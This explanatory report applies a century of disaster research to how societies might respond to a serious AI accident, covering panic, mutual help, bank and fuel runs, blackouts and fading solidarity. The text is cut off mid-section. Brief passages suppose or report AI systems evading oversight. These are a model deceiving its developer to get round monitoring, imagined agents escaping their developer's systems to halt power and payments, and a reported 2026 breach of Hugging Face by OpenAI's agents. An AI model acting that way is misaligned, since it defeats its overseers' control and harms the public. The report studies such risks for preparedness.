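# How societies would likely respond to a serious AI accident: the evidence from disaster research

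## What would count as a serious AI accident, and why look to disaster research?

A serious AI accident is an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system plays a main part in large and visible harm, whether through malfunction, escape from control or misuse. After one, people might help one another or look for culprits, and states might agree on common rules or use the accident against their rivals. No accident on that scale has clearly happened, so nobody can yet observe how a society would respond. However, researchers have studied for about a century how people, organisations and governments behaved in explosions, earthquakes, floods, nuclear accidents and financial crashes, and much of that research is relevant to AI.

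### Accidents, near misses and slow harm

Official definitions have a lower threshold. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), proposes defining a "serious AI incident" as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. One fatal crash of a driverless car would qualify, but it would not be a serious AI accident in the sense above, because the harm, though grave, is not large. An early version of New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable AI models), gives a rough idea of "large". According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield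 and colleagues, 2026), its threshold was 100 people dead or seriously injured, or one billion dollars of damage. The final version dropped those figures and adopted California's definition.

Perset and Aranda reserve "AI disaster" for a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources. Sociologists have long defined disasters similarly. In *Problems of Field Research*, the text of a 1966 talk, Quarantelli (1998) explained that most air crashes are not disasters, however many people die, because they leave the life of the surrounding community intact. A serious AI accident may or may not be a disaster in this sense.

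A near miss is an event that could have done great harm but did little, because of luck or a late catch. Definitions differ on how to treat these events. Perset and Aranda class them as "hazards", separate from incidents. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act counts only harm that has already happened. California's law SB 53 also makes one kind of harmless event reportable, in which a model deceives its own developer to get round monitoring, outside a test, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Aviation and other mature high-risk fields routinely collect near misses. AI has no widely adopted system for doing so, so many AI near misses will probably leave little public trace.

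Slow, accumulated harm is different because it has no single date. Fraud with deepfakes (convincing fake video or audio) does damage every day, but no particular day marks the start of a crisis. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI incidents the distinction epidemiologists make between a steady background level of disease and a sudden surge. Perset and Aranda would let many small incidents add up to a serious one. That may be sensible for a regulator, but disaster research mostly concerns events with a recognisable beginning, so its findings apply far better to surges than to background harm.

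Governments differ on whether they treat AI as an acute or a chronic risk. The United Kingdom's risk register treats it as a chronic driver of other risks and leaves it off the list of acute ones, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026). China classes AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). A Chinese standards committee has also adopted for AI the four phases of the country's emergency law: prevention, early warning, rescue and recovery. Chinese officials would therefore respond to a serious AI accident using a plan first written for earthquakes and epidemics.

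The last term, "warning shot", means a damaging or alarming event, short of global catastrophe, that shows a larger danger to come. A near miss can be a warning shot, but not every serious accident is one. For example, crude trading software could cause a crash that reveals nothing about more capable systems. Many people who write about AI expect a warning shot to be a "Chernobyl moment" that brings states together. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) casts doubt on this with a game-theoretic model in which a warning shot does not by itself change what each competitor gains by moving first.

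### Four example accidents

Four imagined accidents, under fixed names, make the definition concrete.

- In the *agent escape*, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision) get out of their developer's systems and stop payments and electric power in several countries for a week. This is a loss of control: the agents act against their operators' intentions, and the operators cannot promptly stop them.
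- In the *open-weight attack*, criminals disable hospital networks with the help of an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run. The developer cannot recall the model, and other criminals already have the same files.
- In the *market cascade*, AI systems that trade and lend react to one another's errors until prices collapse and markets freeze. Nobody intended harm, and no single system did anything that looks wrong on its own.
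- In the *targeting error*, a military AI system marks a civilian building as a military target, and a strike kills the people inside. An officer approved the strike, so the machine's share of the blame is open to dispute from the first day.

Planners already consider accidents like these. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London institute Chatham House, lists frozen markets, weapons that misidentify targets, power grid failures and a loss of human control among the most likely AI crises. Mengesha and colleagues grade their scenarios on three levels, from systemic or national harm through global catastrophe to a threat to human existence. All four examples belong on the lowest level. This report deliberately keeps to that level because it studies how societies respond, which assumes they are still able to respond.

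### Where disaster research came from

In December 1917 a munitions ship caught fire and exploded in the harbour of Halifax, Nova Scotia. PreventionWeb's *Why we should regard 2017 as the centenary of disaster risk reduction* reports that 1,963 people were killed and 9,000 injured, together 22 per cent of the city's population. Samuel Henry Prince, a local Anglican priest, helped the survivors, then went to Columbia University and wrote a doctoral thesis on the thirty months after the explosion. *The Place of the 1917 Explosion in Halifax Harbor* (1992) describes the thesis as the first systematic social scientific study of a disaster.

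Prince (1920), in *Catastrophe and Social Change*, argued that habit keeps societies mostly as they are. A catastrophe breaks those habits and leaves the community for a while in a state he called "fluidity", which is greater after a bigger shock. He thought that change always follows but may not be an improvement. After a great flood, the people of Galveston, Texas, lost heart and their city fell behind a rival fifty miles away, while Dayton, Ohio, flourished after its own flood. Prince attributed the difference to factors such as morale, leadership and the examples a community had before it, some of which people could influence. His theory is bold given that it rests largely on his observations of one city, where he was a clergyman.

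The next large body of evidence came from war. At the end of the Second World War, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a government inquiry into the effects of air raids, sent interviewers to ask German and Japanese civilians about living through the raids. Charles Fritz, who had worked on the survey, later turned to peacetime disasters. In *Disasters and Mental Health* (1996), written in 1961, he asked why large disasters seemed to leave survivors in such good mental health. By 1961, university teams from Chicago, Oklahoma and Maryland had been visiting disaster sites for some years. Drabek (2019) traces this history in *Launching the DRC*.

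Three sociologists, Enrico Quarantelli, Russell Dynes and Eugene Haas, founded the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University in 1963. The Center's own *History And Current Activities Of The Disaster Research Center* notes that earlier studies had concentrated on victims. The Center instead studied police forces, hospitals, fire departments and other organisations that had to cope with disasters. The federal Office of Civil Defense paid for most of the fieldwork because civil defence planners needed to know how Americans would behave after a nuclear attack. The country had never experienced one, so the researchers studied events such as tornadoes and gas explosions. The field therefore developed by using one kind of disaster as evidence about another, and applying its findings to AI relies on the same kind of analogy.

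### What the methods can show

Quarantelli's talk describes the routine. When the staff heard of a disaster, they rang local radio stations, where people usually knew more than they had broadcast. If the event looked serious, a small team left at once. After the Alaska earthquake of 1964, the Center had five people in Anchorage within 24 hours. On the first visit, the team watched, made contacts and reported which organisations had been under the greatest strain. The Center decided only afterwards whether to go back with a standard list of questions for everyone in an organisation, or for a sample of its staff.

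The researchers hurried for two reasons. People cannot accurately recall later what an observer could have seen at the time, so the researchers checked interviews against their own notes. People also talk more freely during an emergency. After Hurricane Betsy struck New Orleans, Quarantelli walked into the mayor's office without passing a secretary. The Center also tried experiments. In one, it invited police dispatchers from Columbus, Ohio, to what they thought was a communications exercise. The first two sessions were ordinary, but ten minutes into the third, the Center flooded the dispatchers with calls about a simulated plane crash. It based the calls on tapes from a real explosion in Indianapolis.

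The Center was more interested in what hospitals in general tend to do than in how one hospital had performed on one night, so it needed many cases to compare. In *The Disaster Research Center (DRC) Field Studies of Organized Behavior*, Quarantelli (1997) counts more than 450 field studies between 1963 and 1989. A research grant listed on Grantome describes an archive of about 3,000 transcribed interviews and another 5,000 to 6,000 on tape, which later researchers used to study new questions.

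Early interviews and observation are good for establishing who knew what, who acted, in what order, and where the plan broke down. Surveys of the affected population add estimates of how common each experience or response was. Comparing disasters helps to separate what recurs from what was specific to one. But researchers cannot assign disasters at random, and few have measurements from the week before. Michaels, in a book on research after the attacks of 11 September 2001, adds that field conditions often force people to bend or suspend their usual procedures. The evidence is therefore strongest on what people and organisations do in the first days, and weaker on why they do it and what has become of them ten years later.

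### How researchers compare disasters

Five features matter most when researchers compare one disaster with another.

Disasters differ in how quickly they begin. Quarantelli thought a slow flood less likely than an earthquake to disrupt a community, because people have time to prepare. Disasters also differ in whether their cause is natural or human-made. The Center's researchers found little difference between the two in how people behave during the emergency itself. The difference shows later, when people have somebody to blame for a human-made disaster. A third difference is reach. The classic evidence leans towards local disasters, since Prince deliberately left out wars, famines and financial panics as too big to study, and many of his successors also worked on single towns. Finally, disasters differ in how visible they are (radiation, unlike rubble, can't be seen) and in whether people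 agree on the cause.

All four example accidents are sudden and human-made. On the other features they differ, and the entries below are judgements about imagined events.

| Example | Reach | Visibility | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent escape | Several countries | Effects plain, agents hidden | Unclear at first |
| Open-weight attack | One country or more | Effects plain, attackers hidden | Crime clear, culprit and model perhaps not |
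| Market cascade | Worldwide | Mostly figures on screens | Disputed, perhaps for years |
| Targeting error | Local, but between states | Very high | Disputed: machine, data or officer |

The older findings apply more safely to an accident the more it resembles Halifax, where the physical damage was in one place and everybody could see it. The market cascade resembles Halifax the least of the four, so it is the hardest to reason about from the classic studies.

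### Two limits on the argument

The famous cases are a biased sample. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, which led to international safety norms; the financial crisis of 2007–08, which produced new rules for banks; and the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017, after which states strengthened their cybersecurity agencies. People remember these events partly because changes followed. Disasters that changed nothing tend to drop out of the literature on change, so a list of the memorable ones will exaggerate how often shocks lead to reform. The same caution applies to focusing events, the sudden and widely known harms that draw official attention to a problem. Studies that look at communities more broadly find less change than Prince did. Passerini (2000), in *Disasters as Agents of Social Change in Recovery and Reconstruction*, reports a great deal of evidence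 that communities return in the long run to their earlier economic, political and social condition. Wilkinson and colleagues do include the disjointed response to COVID-19 among their cases, and they concede that crises have not reliably produced good governance.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. Abraham and colleagues warn that it overrepresents high-profile cases relative to minor ones because it draws on media reports.

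The other, more basic limit is that no event that is clearly an AI accident has yet caused mass casualties. The 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents resembles the agent escape on a far smaller scale. The difficult case is the American military strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, in which a United Nations mission reported 157 deaths. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Maven Smart System, Palantir's battlefield intelligence platform, had recommended the site as a target. The retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision. As of late October, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry.

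*五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises American press accounts of that inquiry, which point to several causes. The site had been a military facility years before. An intelligence analyst noticed as early as 2019 that its use had changed, but recorded this in a system that was not linked to the main military database. Some staff at US Central Command then relied too heavily on Maven, which they expected to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence. With 157 dead, Minab would pass the threshold in New York's earlier bill, though it is still disputed whether an AI system played a main part in those deaths.

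## Would the public panic?

The public would probably not panic in the narrow sense that disaster researchers give the word. People in disasters seldom do, and strangers often help one another. All four example accidents would still frighten people, and reporters, who use the word more loosely, would probably describe much of what followed as panic. Even calm people can make a bank fail or petrol stations run dry if enough of them withdraw their savings or fill their tanks on the same morning.

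### What researchers mean by panic

In 1954, Quarantelli, of the Disaster Research Center, proposed an influential definition of panic as acute fear, loss of self-control and flight without regard for anyone else. Aguirre (2025) explains in *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters* that Quarantelli considered such flight nonsocial rather than antisocial, because people in panic forget their ordinary ties and duties but don't set out to hurt others. Quarantelli (2001) gives the extreme example in *The Sociology of Panic* of parents who abandon their young children to save themselves.

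Neither fear nor running alone meets this definition. Clarke (2002) writes in *Panic* that surely nobody would call people's fear excessive when they ran from the falling towers of the World Trade Center. Survivors use the word "panic" more loosely. After American Airlines Flight 1420 crashed and burned at Little Rock, Arkansas, in 1999, one passenger told investigators that "panic set in". He had found a hole in the fuselage, tried with several others to widen it, and let a flight attendant and six to eight people out before him. A survey that asks only whether people panicked will therefore count many people who were terrified, and some who acted heroically, as having panicked.

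Panic in the strict sense requires unusual conditions. According to *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*, several must usually occur together: people are in immediate danger of being trapped in a confined space, escape routes seem to be closing fast, flight seems to be the only way to survive, and nobody is available to help. People who know they cannot get out, such as the crew of a sunken submarine, tend not to panic because trying to flee would not help them.

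Ma (2011) defines panic more loosely, as disorganisation due to fear, and so finds it everywhere in major crowd disasters. The evidence includes 48 stampedes on Chinese campuses. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters in practice because frightened and confused people can still be killed in a crush, even if panic in the strict sense is rare.

### How often people panic

Early evidence comes from the bombing of cities in the Second World War. Aguirre reports that the Strategic Bombing Survey found panic was rare among German civilians, most of whom carried on with their work and community life during the raids of 1944–45. In Japan, according to Clarke, some people fled uncontrollably from the Tokyo firestorm, but there was otherwise little chaos. In 1957 Fritz and Harry Williams described similar behavior in peacetime disasters, where people were more likely to help one another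 than to compete. By 1971 Quarantelli and Dynes, in *Images of Disaster Behavior*, were describing the popular picture of how people behave in disasters as a set of myths.

Quarantelli told Clarke that in nearly 700 field studies he would be hard pressed to cite more than "a very few marginal instances" of panic. This is an expert's estimate, and Clarke concedes that nobody has done the full survey of disasters needed to calculate a rate. Much of the evidence also comes from the United States, and Clarke (2003), in *Conceptualizing Responses to Extreme Events*, calls panic quite rare "at least in the United States".

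One of the most closely studied cases is the fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Southgate, Kentucky, which killed 165 people on 28 May 1977. About 1,200 people were in the club's Cabaret Room, which had three exits. The sociologist Norris Johnson found that when staff told the customers to leave, most lined up calmly at the two side doors. Once smoke and fire entered the room, some people screamed, pushed and jumped over tables, but even then most stayed orderly, and helping was more common than aggression. A grand jury nevertheless blamed the victims' "panic", according to US Deadly Events' *1977 — May 28, Beverly Hills Supper Club Fire, Southgate, Kentucky*. The jurors also noted that customers had stayed in their seats after the warning, some until it was too late, which is nearly the opposite of panic. Clarke thinks more people would have lived if they had felt urgency sooner.

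Some of the customers probably died because of loyalty to the people they came with. Johnson and William Feinberg found that members of larger groups were more likely to die (a correlation of 0.79). Aguirre and colleagues found the same pattern in the Station nightclub fire in Rhode Island in 2003, in which 100 of 465 people died. Customers who had come alone took some of the shortest routes out and had the lowest death rates, while members of large groups probably lost time looking for one another. The dead showed no signs of having fought to get out. Mawson (2005) offers the general explanation that people under threat move towards familiar people and places, which may not be safe.

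At the World Trade Center, almost everyone below the floors the aircraft struck survived, which Clarke largely credits to how people behaved. Aguirre summarises an analysis of survivors' accounts in newspapers, which describes people going down the stairs in single file, not cutting in, and passing information and supplies along the line. Later that day, boats took hundreds of thousands of people off Manhattan without an existing plan, and researchers found no panicked competition for places.

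News reports are a poor guide to whether the public has panicked. In 1973 a Swedish radio station broadcast a fictitious news programme about an accident at a nuclear plant. Within an hour other media were reporting widespread panic. Karl Erik Rosengren and colleagues then surveyed the population and found, as Quarantelli recounts, that fewer than 10 per cent of the audience had believed the programme, fewer than 1 per cent had acted on it, and nobody had fled. Early reports of mass panic after a serious AI accident would also deserve suspicion.

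There are exceptions. In July 1974 a bomb exploded unexpectedly in a closed room at the Tower of London while a researcher, D. D. Smith, was present. Aguirre reports that Smith judged that 20 of the 80 people in the room panicked and another 20 acted in a confused manner. Most disaster researchers arrive a day or more later and rely on survivors' accounts, so they may miss some panic that lasts only a few seconds.

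### Why strangers help one another

Clarke argues that people behave well in disasters because they keep following their everyday rules. This explains why they queue and stay courteous, but it is a weaker explanation of why commuters who would not normally speak to one another take risks for one another after a bombing.

The social psychologist John Drury and his colleagues explain why strangers help each other in emergencies through social identity, a person's sense of belonging to a group. Passengers in a railway carriage are normally strangers on separate journeys. When something threatens all of them, their common fate leads many to think of the carriage as "us". People care about members of their own group, even ones they have never met, and find it easier to coordinate with them, so they help each other. The theory also predicts that help should fail among people who feel no common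 threat.

Drury, Cocking and Reicher (2009) tested this in *Everyone for themselves?* by interviewing 21 survivors of 11 emergencies, including sinking ships, stadium disasters, a hotel fire and the evacuation of a London office tower. They recruited people mainly through newspaper advertisements and interviewed each for 45 to 90 minutes. From the transcripts, they identified 12 survivors who had clearly felt strong unity with the crowd and compared them with the other nine.

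| What survivors reported | Strong unity (12) | Weak or no unity (9) |
|---|---|---|
| A shared sense of danger | 92% | 67% |
| Helping other survivors | 66% | 33% |
| Receiving help from other survivors | 66% | 44% |
| Courtesy | 25% | 11% |

Across all the interviews, people recalled 48 cases of survivors helping others and nine of survivors behaving selfishly. About half said there had been "mass panic", but when asked about it, some of them denied it or said that only one or two people had panicked. A passenger on a train that had separated near Grantham, in no obvious danger of death, described people grouping together as they never did on the daily commute. By contrast, a woman at an overcrowded beach party in Brighton, who saw no threat from the incoming tide, felt that everyone except her own friends was the enemy.

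On 7 July 2005, four suicide bombers killed 52 people on three Underground trains and a bus in London. Drury and his colleagues later studied a larger set of accounts, from 90 survivors and 56 witnesses of the bombings. According to Aguirre, their respondents felt united by the experience, helped one another partly for that reason, and took risks for strangers while believing that they were still in danger. *The role of "zero-responders" during 7/7*, based on interviews with 12 survivors and witnesses, also attributes cooperation to a sense of shared fate.

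All these studies rely on what people said afterwards. Survivors may exaggerate their own helpfulness, and those who answer advertisements may not be typical. Drury's team partly allowed for this by also asking about help that people had received or seen. A harder problem is that the evidence for both unity and helping comes from the same interviews. Someone pulled out of a crush by a stranger may feel united with the crowd because of the rescue, in which case the help came first. Because the team interviewed only 21 people, it was right to report just simple percentages. It has good evidence that strangers often help one another. Its explanation that they help because they feel united is plausible but much less certain.

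### Sinking ships

The best-known evidence against this hopeful picture comes from shipwrecks, where passenger lists record who survived. The economists Bruno Frey, David Savage and Benno Torgler compared two in 2010. The Titanic took two hours and forty minutes to sink in 1912, and women and children were more likely to survive than men. The Lusitania sank in 18 minutes after a German submarine torpedoed it in 1915, and people aged 16 to 35, presumably the fittest, were more likely to survive than others. The economists concluded that the instinct to save oneself acts quickly, while social norms take longer to have an effect.

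Two ships are weak evidence for that. In 2012 the economists Mikael Elinder and Oscar Erixson examined 18 shipwrecks involving more than 15,000 people. Captains and crews were more likely to survive than passengers. Women were markedly less likely to survive than men, so the Titanic was a poor guide to shipwrecks in general. Elinder and Erixson summed up behaviour at sea as "every man for himself". They found no link between how long a ship took to sink and how far norms protected women, which counts against Frey, Savage and Torgler's explanation. Whether the captain enforced the rule of women and children first did make a difference.

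That goes further than their data, because a passenger list records who died, not whether people pushed others aside. Sailors knew their ships and the boats, and many women travelled in heavy clothes and could not swim, so more women than men would have died even if everyone had been polite. Still, if men had regularly given up their places, the figures should look different. The shipwrecks show that when there are too few places for everyone, courtesy does not reliably protect the weak, and that someone in authority can change the result.

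### Three blackouts

Quarantelli (1994), in *Looting and Antisocial Behavior in Disasters*, found little support in decades of research for the belief that looting is common in the emergency period of disasters, at least in the West. The major exception is the New York blackout of 1977. The power failed at about 9:30 p.m. on 13 July and stayed off for about 25 hours. Looters and arsonists damaged some 1,600 shops, firefighters dealt with more than 1,000 fires, and the police arrested more than 3,000 people.

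On 14 August 2003 a much larger failure cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. New York again lacked full power for more than a day, yet there was little looting. On 28 April 2025 nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity around midday. Trains stopped, and card payments and mobile phones failed in many places. People queued for water and batteries, listened to the news on portable radios and in some places directed traffic themselves. Public order held, and most people had power again by the next morning.

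The length of the outage cannot explain the difference, because New York was dark for about as long in 2003 as in 1977. Hunger cannot explain it either, because the looting in 1977 started on the first evening. The timing probably mattered, because the 1977 failure came at night and the other two came in daylight. The state of the city probably mattered too. In 1977 New York was close to bankruptcy, had cut its public services and had very high unemployment in the districts where most of the looting took place. Three cases are too few to separate these causes, but they suggest that a blackout mainly provides an opportunity to loot, and that how many people take it depends on conditions that already existed.

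### Runs

Johnson (1987), in *Panic and the Breakdown of Social Order*, attributed selfish behaviour, where it occurred, to unregulated competition rather than panic. In this theory, people turn aggressive and selfish because of how they have come to define the situation. *Where the Smoke Was Coming From* (Young, 2024) applies the idea to bank runs, where money is finite and people hurry to get it before others do.

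Suppose 100 depositors have $1 each in a bank. The bank has invested the money and can repay everyone in full if it has time, but if it has to sell its assets early, it gets only 80 cents on the dollar. If everyone runs on the bank, it sells everything for $80, so the first 80 people in the queue get their dollar and the last 20 get nothing. Even if only 40 people run, the bank must sell $50 of its assets to pay them, which leaves $50 for the 60 who waited, or about 83 cents each.

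A depositor who expects the others to stay at home has no reason to queue. If she expects them all to run, she has an 80 per cent chance of getting her dollar by joining them (assuming that places in the queue are random) and no chance by waiting. Either choice is sensible, but if all 100 depositors run, they can destroy $20 that would have been safe if they had all stayed at home. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig set out the classic model of this in 1983. It also shows why telling people to keep calm may not work. A guarantee that every depositor will be paid works if people believe it, because it removes the reason to run.

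The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, closely matched the example. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion by selling securities early. The next day customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and the bank expected requests for another $100 billion the following morning. Regulators closed it on 10 March. More than 90 per cent of its deposits were above the $250,000 limit for federal insurance, so most of the money was at risk. Customers who knew one another could exchange information online and move their money in minutes. On 12 March the government guaranteed all the deposits. Real losses had already weakened the bank, so fear was not the only cause of its failure, but the run made it fail within two days.

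Petrol shortages can arise in a similar way. On 7 May 2021 a ransomware attack hit the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, whose pipeline carries nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut the pipeline as a precaution and restarted it on 12 May. Meanwhile drivers filled their tanks, and more than half the petrol stations in North Carolina ran out. This can happen without anyone hoarding. If a full tank lasts ten days and the average tank is half full, drivers who all top up on the same day buy five days' worth of petrol. Filling up is prudent for each driver, especially once the neighbours have started.

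### A week without power or payments

The agent escape would stop payments and power for a week, and what follows about it is inference from these earlier events.

Panic in the strict sense, if it happened at all, would be confined to small places, such as a lift or a stopped underground train that was filling with smoke. People elsewhere in a blacked-out city would not be facing a single exit that was closing. Most would spend the first hours trying to find out what had happened and where their relatives were. Without telephones, many would drive or walk to look for them, as customers of the Station nightclub searched for their friends, and this would use up fuel and crowd the roads.

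Helping would be harder than in Halifax or on the London Underground, where survivors could dig through rubble or tend to injured strangers nearby. The people in most danger would be out of sight, in flats on high floors or dependent on medical equipment at home. Help would mean knocking on doors, carrying water upstairs and lending cash. The social identity account gives some reason to expect such help, because neighbours on a dark street share a visible problem. It gives less reason to expect cooperation at shops and petrol stations, where the person ahead in the queue may seem more like a competitor for the last bottles of water than a fellow victim. Households with cash, a full tank or solar panels also do not have quite the same problem as everyone else.

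Runs are therefore a more likely danger than panic. While payments are down, depositors cannot empty their accounts, so they would first rush for whatever banknotes, fuel, food and medicine they could still get. A bank run could come later, on the day the systems restart, or immediately in a neighbouring country where they still work. The loss of communications would slow a run like the one on Silicon Valley Bank, which depended on fast messages, but it would also keep people from hearing that their deposits were safe or that a fuel delivery was on its way. Battery radios, limits on purchases and a guarantee announced in advance would do more to prevent runs than appeals for calm. Runs would be worse in the market cascade, since every phone and trading screen would still be working.

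The blackouts offer little guidance beyond the second day, because power returned to New York in 1977 and 2003, and to most of Spain and Portugal in 2025, before most households had run out of food. By the fourth or fifth day of the agent escape, some families would have no food left and no way to pay for more, and people might already be helping each other less than they did at first. Shopkeepers who gave regular customers credit on the first evening may no longer be able to do so.

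## How long would public solidarity last?

Mutual help would probably be strongest in the first days and weeks after a serious AI accident and weaken within months. This happens after most disasters, because helpers get tired and run short of money and time. When people blame a disaster on a company or a government, distrust, quarrels and lawsuits can last for decades, although the evidence for this comes from a few well-studied places. An AI accident would have many of the features that make such conflict more likely.

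### Altruistic and corrosive communities

In *Communities in Disaster*, Barton (1970) reviewed research on collective stresses ranging from floods to atomic bombing. He used the term "altruistic community" for the rise in mutual help that commonly follows a disaster. In his account, people see the damage or hear about it from neighbours, compare their own losses with those of people who lost more, and sympathise because the victims did nothing to deserve their losses. Once many people are helping, those who don't help risk losing others' respect. By the same reasoning, sympathy should be weaker when the suffering is hard to see or the victims seem partly to blame.

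The sociologist William Freudenburg (1997), in *Contamination, Corrosion and the Social Order*, argued that technological disasters have worse social effects than natural disasters, partly because the harm is ambiguous. They tend to produce a "corrosive community", marked by lasting distrust, conflict and litigation. They also raise the suspicion of "recreancy", his word for the failure of institutions, with or without malice, to do a job that people trusted them to do. Hardly anyone can inspect a reactor or an oil tanker, so everyone depends on specialists, and an accident makes people wonder which other specialists they should stop trusting.

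The change from one kind of community to the other often begins with uncertainty about the harm. Unlike a family whose roof has blown off, a family living near a chemical leak may not know for years whether it has lost anything. Neighbours may judge the same risk differently and come to think one another hysterical or careless. The cause is often disputed too, because a company that admits causing the harm may have to pay for it. As the dispute continues, people ask whose job it was to prevent the accident, and vague or changing answers convince them that the institutions in charge have failed them. Some go to court. Freudenburg observed that lawyers trying to limit their clients' liability often end up blaming the victims, dividing the community and delaying recovery. Then some people receive compensation, while others who believe they lost just as much receive nothing.

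These steps need not come in that order. In Cordova, Alaska, people quarrelled over money years before the main lawsuit came to trial.

### Cordova after the Exxon Valdez

On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound and spilled an estimated 11 million gallons of oil. Cordova is a town of about 2,350 people with no road out, and more than half of its jobs depend directly on fishing. In the months after the spill, some residents received money and others did not. *Long-Term Community Impacts of the Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (Picou and Martin, 2007) describes this as the start of the corrosive community in Cordova. The herring and pink salmon fisheries collapsed in 1992 and 1993. In 1994 a jury awarded more than 40,000 plaintiffs about $5 billion in punitive damages. Exxon appealed repeatedly, and the case ended only in 2008, when the Supreme Court cut the award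 to about $500 million.

Relations had suffered well before the trial. Palinkas, Downs and colleagues surveyed 594 people in 13 Alaskan communities about a year after the spill (*Social, cultural, and psychological impacts of the Exxon Valdez oil spill*, 1993). The more contact people had had with the oil and the clean-up, the more decline they reported in their relations with family, friends and neighbours.

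The sociologist Steven Picou and his colleagues surveyed residents of Cordova repeatedly from 1989. They measured how often unwanted thoughts about the spill had troubled people in the past week, on a scale from 0 to 35. Marshall, Picou and Schlichtmann (2004), in *Technological Disasters*, compared residents who were suing with residents who were not. In 1991 the litigants averaged 12.5 and the others 7.1. By 2000 the gap had widened, with the litigants averaging 14.7 and the others 6.9. Working in fishing predicted stress in 1992 but not in 2000, while being a litigant predicted it in both years.

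In *Disaster, litigation, and the corrosive community*, Picou, Marshall and Gill (2004) used data from three and a half years after the spill to test whether being a litigant led to stress about the litigation, and whether that stress led to distress and a sense that the community was damaged. They concluded that litigation prevents timely recovery from technological disasters.

That conclusion is plausible but stronger than the data support. Residents chose whether to sue, and those who had lost most had most reason to do so. Adjusting for occupation corrects for this only roughly, because two fishermen can lose very different amounts. In the 2006 survey of 372 residents, being a litigant no longer predicted stress about the spill once the analysis included a measure of "litigation disruption". But that measure was based partly on whether people said the litigation caused them stress and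 unpleasant memories, so it was almost bound to predict stress. Picou and Martin are also openly angry with Exxon, whose appeals they call "mindless and frivolous".

The same survey, taken seventeen years after the spill, gives a less bleak picture of Cordova than the word "corrosive" suggests. Although 64 per cent of respondents thought the community more fragmented than before, 94 per cent called it a good place to raise children. Most had a great deal of trust in their relatives (77 per cent) and friends (62 per cent), while 40 per cent had no trust at all in the federal government. By then, trust in institutions was much more damaged than people's closest relationships.

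### Stress near Three Mile Island

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, is a clearer case of invisible harm. Researchers have found no evidence that any resident received enough radiation to cause physical illness. In August 1980, 17 months later, the psychologist Andrew Baum and his colleagues compared 38 people living nearby with 32 near an undamaged nuclear plant, 24 near a coal plant and 27 near no plant. The Three Mile Island group reported more symptoms of stress, did worse on tasks and had higher levels of stress hormones, according to *Social and Mental Health Impact of Nuclear Disaster in Survivors* (Longmuir and Agyapong, 2021). In January 1984, Davidson and Baum still found such differences between 52 residents and 35 people who lived at least 80 miles away. Baum, Cohen and Hall linked the lasting stress to a feeling of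 lost control and to frequent, unwanted memories of the accident.

These groups were small, and larger studies suggest milder effects. Another team followed 257 mothers near Three Mile Island and 104 near a plant that had laid off many workers, and found similar levels of symptoms in both groups, which suggests that losing a wage was about as distressing as living near the damaged reactor. *Mental Health Consequences of the Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima Nuclear Disasters* (Oe, Takebayashi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 35 studies that followed people over time. In the four studies that grouped people by the course of their symptoms, more than half of the participants were in groups with few symptoms.

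People may remain distrustful after their distress fades. Longmuir and Agyapong describe a study of 64 people who still lived near Three Mile Island in 1989. Their symptoms had eased since 1985, but they had less faith in experts than before and were more afraid of cancer.

### How support runs out

Solidarity fades even when there is nobody to blame. The psychologists Krzysztof Kaniasty and Fran Norris distinguish the help people receive after a disaster from the help they believe they could count on. A great deal of help arrives at first, but rebuilding takes months, the usual helpers have losses of their own, and friends move away or grow tired of the subject. Help then falls below what people need, and they stop believing they can count on it.

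In 1996 Norris and Kaniasty proposed that generous early help protects people from this loss of confidence. Their data, collected 12 and 24 months after Hurricane Hugo and 6 and 28 months after Hurricane Andrew, fitted the idea well. Kaniasty's *Predicting Social Psychological Well-Being Following Trauma* (2012) studied the rise and decline of support among 285 survivors in the year after a severe flood in south-western Poland in 1997. *Received support in the aftermath of Hurricane Florence* (2021) interviewed 261 rural survivors three times and found that those who had received less help by the second interview felt less community solidarity by the third.

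This can happen even when people keep their homes. *Long-term mental health and social support in victims of disaster* found that survivors and bereaved relatives felt markedly less supported than the general population, even though they had returned to intact homes and communities.

Most of these researchers began their interviews at least five months after the disaster, so they could not observe exactly when solidarity peaked. Opinion polls from the COVID-19 pandemic give a better idea of the timing.

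### COVID-19

In late March 2020, More in Common's *COVID-19* (2020) surveyed 2,000 Americans, repeating questions the organisation had asked in 2018. The share who thought "we're all in it together" had risen from 63 to 90 per cent. Hedgeye's *NEWSWIRE* (2020) reported Pew Research Center polling that showed a very different mood by that summer. A later Pew survey shows how Americans remembered the pandemic more than four years after it began.

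| Date | What Americans told pollsters |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 4% called the country unified and 62% very divided |
| Late March 2020 | 32% called it unified and 22% very divided |
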